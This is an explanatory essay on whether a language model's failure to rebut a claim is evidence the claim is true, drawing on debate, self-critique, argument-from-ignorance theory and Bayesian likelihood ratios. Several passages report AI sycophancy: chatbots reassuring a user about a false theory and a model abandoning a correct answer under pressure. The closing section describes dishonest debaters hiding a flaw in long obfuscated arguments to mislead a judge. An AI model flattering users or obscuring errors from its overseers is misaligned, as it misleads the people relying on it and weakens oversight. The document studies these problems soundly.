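# Can a Model's Failure to Argue Against a Claim Signal That the Claim Is True?

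## What counts as failing to argue against a claim

Large language models can argue for or against almost any claim on request. Many people test their beliefs by asking a model to rebut a claim or find the flaw in an answer. If the model finds no good objection, they consider the claim or answer more likely to be right. Software does the same without human review, using one model to search another's output for errors and accepting the output if it finds none. Whether a model's failure to find a good objection is evidence of truth depends on why it failed, and the reasons vary.

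Suppose a café owner believes a second branch would pay for itself within a year. She uses a ready-made prompt, such as Reboot Foundation's *Devils Advocate Prompt* (2026), to get a model's three most compelling arguments against her plan. The model replies that rents could rise, good staff are hard to find, and a rival might open nearby. She had already thought of all three. She concludes that the plan must be sound if this is the strongest case a model trained on so much text can make, and she signs the lease.

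The café owner has seen a *failed rebuttal*, in which a model asked to argue against a claim produces no objection that anyone accepts as good. The *critic* is the model that looks for objections to a claim or errors in an answer. The *judge* is the person or other model that decides whether an objection is good, or which side of an argument is right. The café owner is her own judge, ruling on objections to a plan she would like to go ahead with.

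### Outcomes that look alike from outside

A model can fail to rebut a claim in at least five ways, and a user who sees only the result may not be able to tell which one happened.

The critic may concede by agreeing with the claim. In experiments from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second model chooses whether to agree or disagree. The critic may also return nothing. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model is prompted to give only valid and convincing arguments on both sides of a claim, and to write "N/A" if it has none.

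A refusal is different from a failed attempt to argue against a claim. *Who Flips?* (2026) asks models to argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and to give a fixed marker if they refuse. The experimenters then drop the refused item from the next stage. That seems right, since a refusal may reflect a rule about what the model will argue for rather than the strength of the arguments.

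Other critics do object, but the judge rejects their objections. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, rank models by having them attack one another's answers to mathematical questions. An answer wins its round if the critic accepts it or if the judges reject the critic's objection. This is reasonable for scoring a contest, but the two results could differ as evidence about the answer, because a rejected objection at least shows where the critic looked for an error.

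Finally, the critic may raise an objection and withdraw it when the user replies. Models do abandon correct positions under light pressure. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gives an example in which Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus after hearing that most people disagreed. A critic with this habit will drop a sound objection as readily as a bad one. The wider tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy is usually called *sycophancy*.

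The design of the request determines which of these events can happen. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) forced their critic to produce a critique even of a perfect answer. Such a critic can fail only by producing a bad objection, so detecting the failure depends entirely on the judge.

Some systems add a verdict of "not settled", which ordinary users rarely have in mind. The proof checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) marks a step of a proof as flawed only when it can produce a *witness*. A witness is a short piece of evidence, such as a counterexample, that shows a claim is false and that a judge can check on its own. The checker marks a step as verified only when the reasoning is complete and every outside result has a proof or a citation. All other steps stay open. Under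 these rules, a failed search for flaws does not count as verification, although the café owner treated it that way.

### Who does the criticising

The critic may be the model that produced or defended the claim, a copy of that model with no memory of the conversation, or a different model. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes a case involving several of these. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no mathematical training, came to believe over about three weeks with ChatGPT that he had discovered a revolutionary theory of numbers. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether he was crazy, and once whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it reassured him each time. He took the theory to Google's Gemini, which answered that if the theory were viable, he would be an almost unprecedented genius. Later he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked neutrally, as a hypothetical,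 how likely it was that someone who had made such a discovery with a chatbot's help was wrong. Gemini now put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero.

So a second model helped only once the conversation was new and the question no longer leaned towards an answer, though a single case cannot separate the effects of those two changes. The blog post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) recommends both. It suggests going to a model that has not discussed the idea, with memory and personalisation switched off, and using a prompt that does not reveal whose idea it is. The devil's advocate prompt does reveal this, because it has the user introduce the idea with the words "I'm planning to". The post also warns against taking the criticism back to the first model, which may well persuade the user to dismiss it.

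A fresh copy of the model is free from the pressure of the old conversation, but it has the same training and presumably many of the same blind spots. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to criticise, so that the critic would also know about any mistake the answerer "knows about". But a mistake the answerer doesn't know about will probably get past the critic too.

### Where people and systems rely on it

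Users who test their own ideas are the most visible group, but models also check their own answers before a user sees them, and mathematicians filter AI-written proofs in a similar way. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes one system that runs a proof generator and a verifier in a loop, and another in which one AI agent proposes errors and a second validates them. When OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research, it ran a back-and-forth between its proof-writing model and ChatGPT, partly for verification.

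In training, the inference can shape the next model. Elasky and colleagues treat the judge's verdict as a reward label, which tells the model which of its answers were good. In their account, wrongly rejecting a good answer only means the model misses a reward, but endorsing a wrong answer because no objection persuaded the judge is worse, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

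### Origins in debate and self-critique

Two older papers supplied most of the ideas. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, wrote *AI safety via debate* (2018) to find a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In a *debate*, two models argue before a judge, either taking opposite sides or with one proposing and the other criticising. In the original version, which is a zero-sum game, both models see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner.

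Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it does not believe another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge is supposed to rely on this failure to rebut. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that experiments must determine whether this holds in a given setting. Their own experiment was small and used an image classifier as the judge.

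Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer before a judge and nobody argues back. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns the consultant one of two opposing statements to defend over three rounds, and the judge asks follow-up questions. Elasky and colleagues instead let the consultant defend its own answer, so that consultancy does not look bad because the model was forced to argue for something it would not endorse.

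*Self-critique*, a model's search for errors in its own output, took its modern form in a 2022 paper by Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI. They trained models to summarise texts and to write critiques of the summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The paper also distinguished between judging whether a summary contains flaws, a yes-or-no question, and writing down a flaw. The models' critiques did not clearly catch up with their yes-or-no judgements as the models grew, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". A model can therefore fail to argue against a claim even when it has information that counts against it.

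### The inference as four premises

Spelled out, the step from "the model had no good objection" to "the claim is true" needs something like the following.

1. If the claim is false, a refutation exists that someone could find.
2. This critic would find it.
3. Having found it, the critic would state it.
4. If the claim is true, no objection to it would pass as good.

A refutation here means an objection that is correct and that the judge can recognise as correct. Without the second condition, a critic could raise a correct objection and still fail because the judge dismissed it.

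The café example shows how each premise can fail. If the second branch will fail because of a recession that nobody can foresee, the claim is false but there is no objection to find, so premise 1 fails. Suppose instead that most of the owner's current revenue comes from an office block that is about to close. Anyone who knew this could refute the plan, but if she never mentioned the office block, the model couldn't have found the objection, and premise 2 fails. If she did mention it, but the model left the objection out or softened it because she had written so warmly about the new location, premise 3 fails. Premise 4 can fail when the plan is good, because rents may rise for good cafés too, and a more anxious owner might have found that objection decisive.

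If premises 1 to 3 held without exception, a false claim would always meet an objection that the judge accepts, and a failed rebuttal would prove the claim true. In practice each holds only some of the time, so premise 4 matters too. If a critic can produce a plausible objection to anything, and the judge accepts most of these objections, true claims are rejected about as often as false ones, and the few claims that survive are no more likely to be true than the rest.

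Debate addresses the worry about premise 3 because a debater who holds back a winning objection loses. A chatbot talking to a customer has no such incentive to object, and sycophancy makes it more likely to hold objections back.

### Measuring whether confidence is deserved

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) defines confidence as *calibrated* when it matches the probability of being correct, so that about 80% of the claims held with 80% confidence turn out true. If someone becomes 80% sure of a claim after a failed rebuttal, that one case can't show whether 80% was the right figure, but many such cases can. Three measures recur in the experiments.

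- *Expected calibration error* sorts claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more. If a model gives 90% to ten claims of which six are true, and 50% to ten others of which five are true, the gaps are 0.3 and 0 and the error is 0.15.
- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 on a true claim and 0.81 on a false one, which gives a score of 0.41 for the pair.
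- The *area under the ROC curve* is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If two true claims get 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones get 0.7 and 0.2, the true claim comes out ahead in three of the four pairings and the area is 0.75.

A model can rank claims well and still be poorly calibrated. One that gives 99% to every true claim and 98% to every false one ranks them perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1, but its calibration error is about 0.49 if half the claims are false. A critic's failures might likewise be useful for sorting claims into more and less likely but a poor basis for assigning any particular percentage.

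All three measures require someone to know the right answers. A *consistency check* doesn't, because it tests whether a model's answers to logically related questions fit together. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It assigns 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. We can tell that at least one of those figures must be too high without knowing when he was born.

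## How much evidence a failed rebuttal provides

Logic textbooks call the inference from "nobody has shown this to be false" to "this is true" the *argument from ignorance*. They usually list it as a fallacy, with an example such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". Yet some arguments of this kind seem reasonable. A doctor who calls a drug safe because no side effects appeared in trials is also relying on what nobody found. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain what separates the good arguments from the bad ones, and most of their answers apply directly to a failed rebuttal.

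### When missing evidence counts

The name "argument from ignorance" comes from John Locke, who used it in 1690 to describe a debating tactic. *On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) explains that Locke's arguer insists that an opponent either accept the proof offered or produce a better one. The café owner did something similar when she took the model's weak case against a second branch as a reason to sign the lease.

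Walton is the best-known defender of the argument from ignorance in its modern sense. In *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996), he holds that it is a common and legitimate form of reasoning. His basic scheme concludes that A is false from two premises: if A were true, people would know it, and people do not know it. The argument's strength depends mainly on the first premise. For example, a railway timetable normally lists every stop, so if it doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, a passenger can infer that the train doesn't stop there.

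Hinton also gives the reverse form of the argument, which is the one that applies to a failed rebuttal. In this form, we conclude that a claim is true because we have no reliable evidence against it and could reasonably expect to have such evidence if it were false. The conclusion is provisional, and we can challenge it by asking whether the evidence really is missing and whether anyone should have expected it. Hinton thinks the argument usually depends on the second question, which the café owner never considered. The first three premises of her inference (a refutation exists, this critic would find it, and the critic would state it) are in effect the conditions she would need in order to expect evidence against a bad plan.

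Hinton makes two objections to Walton that matter here. The first is that "people would know it" doesn't specify who would know or why. The landlord may know that the office block is about to close, but that doesn't help the café owner if neither she nor the model knows it. The second is to Walton's example of someone who doesn't know that a gun is unloaded and infers that it is loaded. Hinton replies that we infer only that it *might* be loaded, and act accordingly. Deciding what to believe is separate from deciding what to do, and a failed rebuttal could make it more likely that a plan will work without making it wise to sign a long lease.

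The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst reject the inference altogether. In their rules for a critical discussion, which *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) compares with Walton's approach, someone who fails to defend a position must withdraw it, but nothing follows about the opposite position. A person who concludes that the opposite is true overlooks the possibility of holding no position. When a scientific hypothesis survives an attempt to falsify it, they conclude only that nobody has shown it to be false. Marro and colleagues are similarly careful about their contest between models. An answer is wrong if a judge confirms a witness against it, but if it draws no witness, it has only survived scrutiny.

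That is correct about proof, but someone deciding about a lease needs to know how likely the plan is to work, and "not refuted" doesn't give her a probability.

### The Bayesian defence

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, use probability to analyze the argument and hold that the textbook examples are weak but not unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend the approach to other supposed fallacies and claim that arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content.

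*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) uses the example of a test for whether a drug is toxic. The test's *sensitivity* is the chance that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, and its *selectivity* is the chance that it shows none if the drug is safe. These two values and the *prior*, which is how likely toxicity seemed before the test, determine how confident we should be that the drug is safe after a clean result. On this account, the ghost argument is weak because our ways of detecting ghosts are poor and ghosts were unlikely to begin with.

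One might still object that the ghost argument goes from a lack of evidence *against* something to the conclusion that it exists, whereas the drug argument goes from a lack of evidence *for* toxicity to its absence. *Conceptualizing fallacies* treats this difference as important, and holds that a premise like "if X were not the case, we would have found evidence" contains no positive knowledge. Hahn and colleagues answer with the example of a staff picnic. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming, and hear that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has replied yet, this is no evidence that he is coming. If everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, your confidence should rise with the share of colleagues who have replied. Knowing how complete the replies are is positive knowledge, so the objection seems to fail. This completeness, which is a matter of degree, is called *epistemic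 closure*.

A failed rebuttal works the same way as the news about Smith. How much evidence it provides depends on how reliably the critic would have rebutted the claim if it were false.

People's intuitions roughly follow this account. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff short dialogues and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and arguments from an unreliable one 3.21. Whether the argument was positive or negative mattered much less (4.53 against 4.27). In a second experiment, 72 students judged arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Arguments with the form of the ghost example averaged 3.36, clearly above zero. In the library case they were rated higher than ordinary negative arguments (6.16 against 4.0). These ratings suggest that people give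 arguments of this form some weight, though they can't show that the participants were right.

Some philosophers say that the ghost argument fails because it shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this names the weakness without explaining it. If missing evidence is sometimes a good reason, someone who offers it has met the burden, and we still need to explain why the ghost case is different. A harder problem for the Bayesian account, at least when applied to a chatbot, is obtaining the probabilities it requires. A laboratory can measure a drug test's sensitivity by running it on drugs known to be toxic, but the café owner has no comparable record for her critic.

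### Open invitations and missing rivals

John Stuart Mill relied on a version of the inference in his 1859 defense of free discussion. He thought our best-supported beliefs have no protection except a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them wrong. If nobody accepts the invitation, or somebody tries and fails, we are still far from certain, but we have done as well as human reason allows and may act on the belief. One exchange with one model falls far short of his conditions, which are that opponents have every opportunity to contest the belief, the invitation stays open, and the believer listens to people of every opinion.

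An invitation to refute a false belief may also go unanswered because few people can see what is wrong with the belief and those few keep quiet. Mill himself thought that only one person in a hundred can judge a question that isn't self-evident, and that social disapproval in England led people to disguise their heretical opinions without giving them up.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, examine whether a scientific community's failure to find a rival to a theory can support that theory. Physicists cannot yet test string theory directly, but some trust it partly because long effort has produced no rival. String theory itself does not predict whether physicists will find a rival, so Dawid and colleagues connect the failed search to the theory through the number of possible rivals. If there are few, the search is more likely to fail, and the theory is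 also more likely to be *empirically adequate*, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. The failed search therefore supports the theory by making it more probable that few rivals exist.

They prove this from five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows how many rivals exist, the failed search carries no further information about the theory.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
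3. More rivals never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More rivals never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. For at least two numbers of rivals that we consider possible, the smaller number makes adequacy strictly more likely and, at some level of difficulty, a failed search strictly more likely too.

The proof compares possible numbers of rivals in pairs. For each pair, it multiplies the difference in the chance of adequacy by the difference in the chance of a failed search. Assumptions 3 and 4 ensure that the two differences never have opposite signs, so no product is negative, and assumption 5 ensures that at least one product is positive. The sum is therefore positive, which means that adequacy and a failed search occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The result holds even for a sceptic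 who suspects that there are infinitely many rivals, as long as they aren't certain of it.

The theorem establishes only that the support is greater than zero. Tushar Menon argued that the support is significant only if one implausibly tunes the prior probabilities for the number of rivals. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required priors are plausible in a research field with a record of success. van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, since it can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence.

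Dawid and colleagues caution that a failed search for alternatives to a theory also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and may support that hypothesis more than it supports the theory. Similarly, a model may find nothing wrong with a claim because the claim is true or because finding the flaw is too hard for the model.

### The likelihood ratio

The standard measure of how far a piece of evidence should move us is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An illustrative model of a failed rebuttal needs four numbers:

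- r is the share of false claims that have a findable refutation.
- d is the chance that the critic finds the refutation when there is one.
- v is the chance that the critic states it, having found it.
- a is the chance that a true claim draws an objection that the judge accepts.

If the claim is true, the rebuttal fails unless the judge accepts a bad objection, so the probability of failure is 1 − a. If the claim is false, a successful rebuttal requires that a refutation exists, that the critic finds it and that the critic states it. The chance of all three is r × d × v, so the probability of failure is 1 − r × d × v. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

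**likelihood ratio = (1 − a) / (1 − r × d × v)**

In Hahn and colleagues' terms, an accepted objection is a positive result on a test for falsehood. The test's sensitivity is r × d × v, and its selectivity is 1 − a.

A critic that is fairly good at every step might have r = 0.9, d = 0.7, v = 0.8 and a = 0.1, though these values are invented. If it examines 1,000 claims, half of them true, it raises bad objections to 50 of the 500 true claims, and the other 450 survive. Of the 500 false claims, 450 have a findable refutation. The critic finds 315 of these refutations and states 252, so 248 false claims survive. In total, 698 claims survive, and about 64% of them are true. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.496, or about 1.8.

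That gain is small for a critic that does each step well most of the time, because the three probabilities multiply and the critic catches only about half of the false claims. With r = 0.98, d = 0.95 and v = 0.95, it catches 88% of them, the ratio rises to about 7.8, and a prior of 50% becomes about 89%.

The formula makes two simplifications, one that overstates the ratio and one that understates it. First, it assumes that the judge accepts every sound objection, which someone judging her own plan may not do. If the café owner dismisses half of the sound objections she hears, the ratio in the first case falls from 1.8 to 1.2, and a prior of 50% rises only to 55%. Second, the formula ignores the false claims that are defeated by bogus objections. Suppose that bogus objections defeat 10% of the false claims that escape a sound objection, the same rate as for true claims. Then the factor of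 1 − a cancels and the ratio becomes 1 / (1 − r × d × v), or about 2.0.

A critic that never objects has v = 0 and a = 0, so the ratio is exactly 1. It fails to object whether the claim is true or false, so a user who started at 50% should stay there. A critic comes closer to this if it tends to accept claims simply because someone presents them, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. The ratio is also 1 if accepted objections are as common for true claims as for false ones, however many objections the critic makes.

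Successful objections usually provide more evidence than failed ones. In the first case, an accepted objection is about five times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (0.504 against 0.1), so it lowers a 50% prior to about 17%, while a failed rebuttal raises it only to 64%. Hahn and colleagues show that, starting from even odds, a positive result is more informative than a negative one whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions, as does any critic that rarely makes a bad objection but misses many good ones.

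### Base rates

The probability of a claim after a failed rebuttal depends on its prior probability as well as the likelihood ratio, which is the same whatever the prior. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a ratio of 1.8 turns this into 1.8 to 9, or about 17%. Even the stronger critic's ratio of 7.8 raises the probability to only about 46%.

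The effect is largest for the claims that excite people most. Suppose one in 10,000 theories like the one Allan Brooks developed with ChatGPT is right, which may be an overestimate. If the stronger critic had examined his theory honestly and found no flaw, the chance that it was right would have risen to roughly one in 1,300.

Users usually don't know how good the critic is, though everything so far assumes they do. Suppose a user starts at 50% on a claim and thinks the critic is equally likely to be the strong one or one that never objects. After a failed rebuttal, the probability of the claim should rise to 63%, and the probability that the critic never objects should rise from 50% to 66%. This example quantifies the caveat from Dawid and colleagues, and it gives the user a reason to test the critic on claims with known errors before relying on its failed rebuttals.

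### Repeating the attempt

It is easy to run the critic several times. If the failures are independent, meaning that earlier failures don't make later ones more likely once we fix whether the claim is true, their ratios multiply. Five independent failures of the first critic, each with a ratio of about 1.8, give a combined ratio of nearly 20 when calculated from the unrounded value. This raises a prior of 50% to about 95%.

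But five runs of one model may all miss the same errors. In the extreme case, the other four runs miss every error the first one misses, so five failures provide no more evidence than one and the ratio stays at 1.8. Researchers would have to measure how often real critics miss the same errors.

Even partial overlap in the runs' failures limits how much evidence repeated failures can provide. Suppose the critic would fail to rebut 30% of false claims no matter how many times it tried. The probability that every run fails is then at least 0.3 for a false claim and at most 1 for a true one. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, so no number of failed runs can raise a prior of 50% above 77%.

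| Attempt | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 10% becomes | Prior of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that never objects | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| First critic, one run | 1.8 | 17% | 64% |
| First critic, five runs with identical blind spots | 1.8 | 17% | 64% |
| Any number of runs, 30% of false claims always escape | at most 3.3 | at most 27% | at most 77% |
| Stronger critic, one run | 7.8 | 46% | 89% |
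| First critic, five fully independent failures | about 20 | 69% | 95% |

The last row overstates the evidence because failures can't be fully independent. Whether a false claim has a findable refutation doesn't change between runs. With r = 0.9, a tenth of false claims have none, so no run can refute them. If each run has an independent chance of finding and stating any refutation that exists, and of raising a bad objection, five failures give a ratio of about 5 and raise a prior of 50% to about 84%.

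Using different critics should help more than rerunning one, provided they miss different things. To select questions for their benchmark, Marro and colleagues have every other model in the pool criticize the question author's own answer, and a single upheld critique excludes the question. They note that passing is relative to those critics, the judge and the effort spent, and that stronger critics might find errors these ones missed. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that how likely the evidence is to fail to single out one scientific theory depends on social and historical factors, such as the structure of scientific communities. Failed searches by a hundred physicists with the same training and assumptions presumably provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

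More and better critics can raise d and v but not r. If a tenth of false claims have no refutation that anyone could find, the ratio can't exceed 10, even with critics that never miss a findable refutation and never raise a bad objection.

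## Which false claims have a refutation that can be found

The share of false claims with a findable refutation, r, depends on the kind of claim. For some kinds it is close to 1, and for others it stays near 0 no matter how good the critic is.

### Claims about everything and claims about something

A false *universal* claim always has a counterexample, but a false *existence* claim usually has no short refutation. Suppose the café owner says that every coffee supplier in town charges more than hers. If she is wrong, a critic can refute her with the price list of one cheaper supplier. Now suppose she says that a second branch would be profitable somewhere in town. If she is wrong, a critic would have to rule out every site or find a general reason why none could work.

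Computer scientists draw a similar line between yes-or-no questions. One such question is whether a van can visit 200 addresses in under 300 kilometres. A route proves that the answer is yes, and anyone can check it by adding up the distances. Questions whose "yes" has a short, easily checked proof form the class *NP*, and questions whose "no" has one form the class *co-NP*. The van question is in NP, but nobody knows a short form of proof that would work whenever the answer is no. So a critic can refute the false claim "there is no such route" by producing a route, but may have no comparable refutation of the false claim "there is such a route". Most computer scientists expect NP and co-NP to differ, in which case no short, easily checked form of proof can cover every "no" for questions like this one.

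Some false claims that something exists can still be refuted. A critic can refute "something on this menu is vegan" by reading the whole menu, and can refute "there is a largest prime number" with Euclid's short argument.

At the other extreme, a false claim that something exists may have no refutation at all. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ask AI models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They note that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, so that neither it nor its negation has a proof. This can happen to a false claim that some whole number passes a mechanical test, because every number may fail without any one proof covering them all. If the false claim is instead that every number passes, any number that fails is a disproof.

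Everyday claims raise other difficulties.

| Claim | What would refute it if it is false | Why a critic may not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Every supplier charges more than mine | One cheaper supplier | The price list isn't public |
| Some site in town would pay | A survey of all sites, or a reason that covers them all | There are too many sites |
| This building was a bakery in 1890 | A record of some other use | Nobody kept the record |
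| The new branch will make a profit next year | Next year's accounts | They don't exist yet |
| Keeping staff happy matters more than profit | At most, a factual error or inconsistency in the reasons for it | No fact may settle the question |

The café owner's original claim was a forecast without a probability. Forecasts with a probability are even harder to refute, because a "70% chance of profit" is compatible with either result. Formal work on checking often leaves out such cases. For example, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) restrict the guarantees in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* to statements with a definite truth value.

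### Answers that survive criticism

Mathematics is one of the fields best suited to the inference, which is why Marro and colleagues chose it for their contest between models. They call a field *witness-admitting* if wrong answers in it have witnesses that a judge can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. A witness could be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test case or an algebra mistake. They say that subjective evaluation and existence claims without constructive proofs lack this structure, and they leave open whether the method could work for ethics or policy analysis.

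Within such a field, they replace correctness with *critique-resilient correctness*. An answer has this property, relative to a set of critics, a verifier and a budget of effort, if no critic produces an objection that the verifier upholds within the budget. The verifier may also reject an objection or leave it unresolved, but must never uphold a bad witness. A critic may allege either an error or *obscurity*, which means that the answer skips too much for anyone to check it within the budget. An upheld charge of obscurity defeats the answer even if nobody has shown it to be wrong, so a model gains nothing by writing a proof too obscure to check.

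Eight models took part, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all. The other seven models tried to answer each question, and the model that wrote it acted as critic. If the critic objected to an answer, it and the answering model could argue for up to five turns each before the uninvolved models voted. Any vote that wasn't unanimous went to people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science.

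The answer survived in 1,226 of the 1,897 contests that counted. In about 1,200 of those, the critic accepted the answer, and in the other 25 or so, the judges rejected the critic's objection. Acceptance doesn't show where the critic looked for errors. The method did rank models well, as its ranking by answering skill correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions.

Marro and colleagues don't report how many of the surviving answers were right, and no one graded them against known solutions. The nearest evidence comes from a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other. Each of those pairs must contain at least one error that the critics missed. The rate was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from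 the four strongest models.

Marro and colleagues take this to suggest that the contest lets through fewer errors as models improve. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 also judged 97% to 99% of the four strongest models' answers correct, so there were few errors to let through. Two models that make the same mistake also don't contradict each other. The figures for GPT-3.5 are more informative. Nine of its 62 surviving answers contradicted Claude's, so if Claude was right in all nine cases, at least one in seven surviving answers was wrong. Survival was probably still considerable evidence that an answer was correct, because GPT-5.4 judged only 16% of all GPT-3.5's answers correct.

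Marro and colleagues also considered scoring models separately as critics, but dropped the idea because, when an answer survived a contest, they couldn't tell from the result whether the question was easy or the critic had missed a real error.

### Counterexamples that nobody finds

A false claim can have a counterexample that a critic can't find in practice. In 1919 George Pólya considered the statement that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). C. Brian Haselgrove proved it false in 1958, but the smallest limit at which it fails is 906,150,257, which is too high for anyone to reach by hand. A modern computer can check that many numbers quickly, so a model that can run code could refute the claim, while a model that only reasons in text would probably fail. Whether a refutation can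 be found therefore depends on the critic's tools and budget as well as on the claim.

The Mertens conjecture is harder to refute by example. It concerns a running total over the positive whole numbers. A number with a repeated prime factor adds nothing to the total. Any other number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture was that, for every n above 1, the absolute value of the total up to n is less than the square root of n. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that the total exceeds 1.06 times the square root of n for some n, but their proof didn't identify such an n. Later computations found no counterexample up to 10<sup>16</sup>, so someone who accepted only explicit counterexamples would still believe the conjecture.

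The Jacobian conjecture turned out to have a counterexample that is easy to write down. The conjecture dates from 1884 and concerns *polynomial maps*, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives that measures how the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Adamczewski and Bloom record that on 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, discovered using Claude Fable 5. It is routine to check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to undo. Mathematicians had failed to find a counterexample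 for more than a century, even though the conjecture was false. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark shows that a failed refutation can mean little on hard problems. They gave each of five models up to $300 of computing per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Unless a conjecture is independent of the axioms, either it or its negation is false, so on nearly every conjecture each model failed to refute a false claim. The missing disproof gave no more reason to believe the conjecture than to believe its negation, which the model hadn't disproved either. The figures don't carry over to ordinary claims, because these were among the hardest problems Bloom could choose and a model may have found an argument that it couldn't put into Lean.

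### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

People often give a critic both a claim and an argument for it. If the claim is false and the argument is complete, the argument must contain a flaw, but finding the flaw can be much harder than knowing it exists.

When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020). Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which is also what a dishonest debater would say about a long, sound argument.

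Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and argues first that there is no prime factor below X, then that there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these steps is false, but she can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number, which takes far more computing power than she has. If she presents the quick test and a proof that it works, her opponent can reply that this proof must also have a mistake somewhere.

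Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in her proof would be easy to find while factors are hard to find, so a failure to find mistakes supports her but a failure to find factors doesn't support her opponent. The physics questions in their experiments were more troublesome, because Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they had written out less than halfway already had about 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

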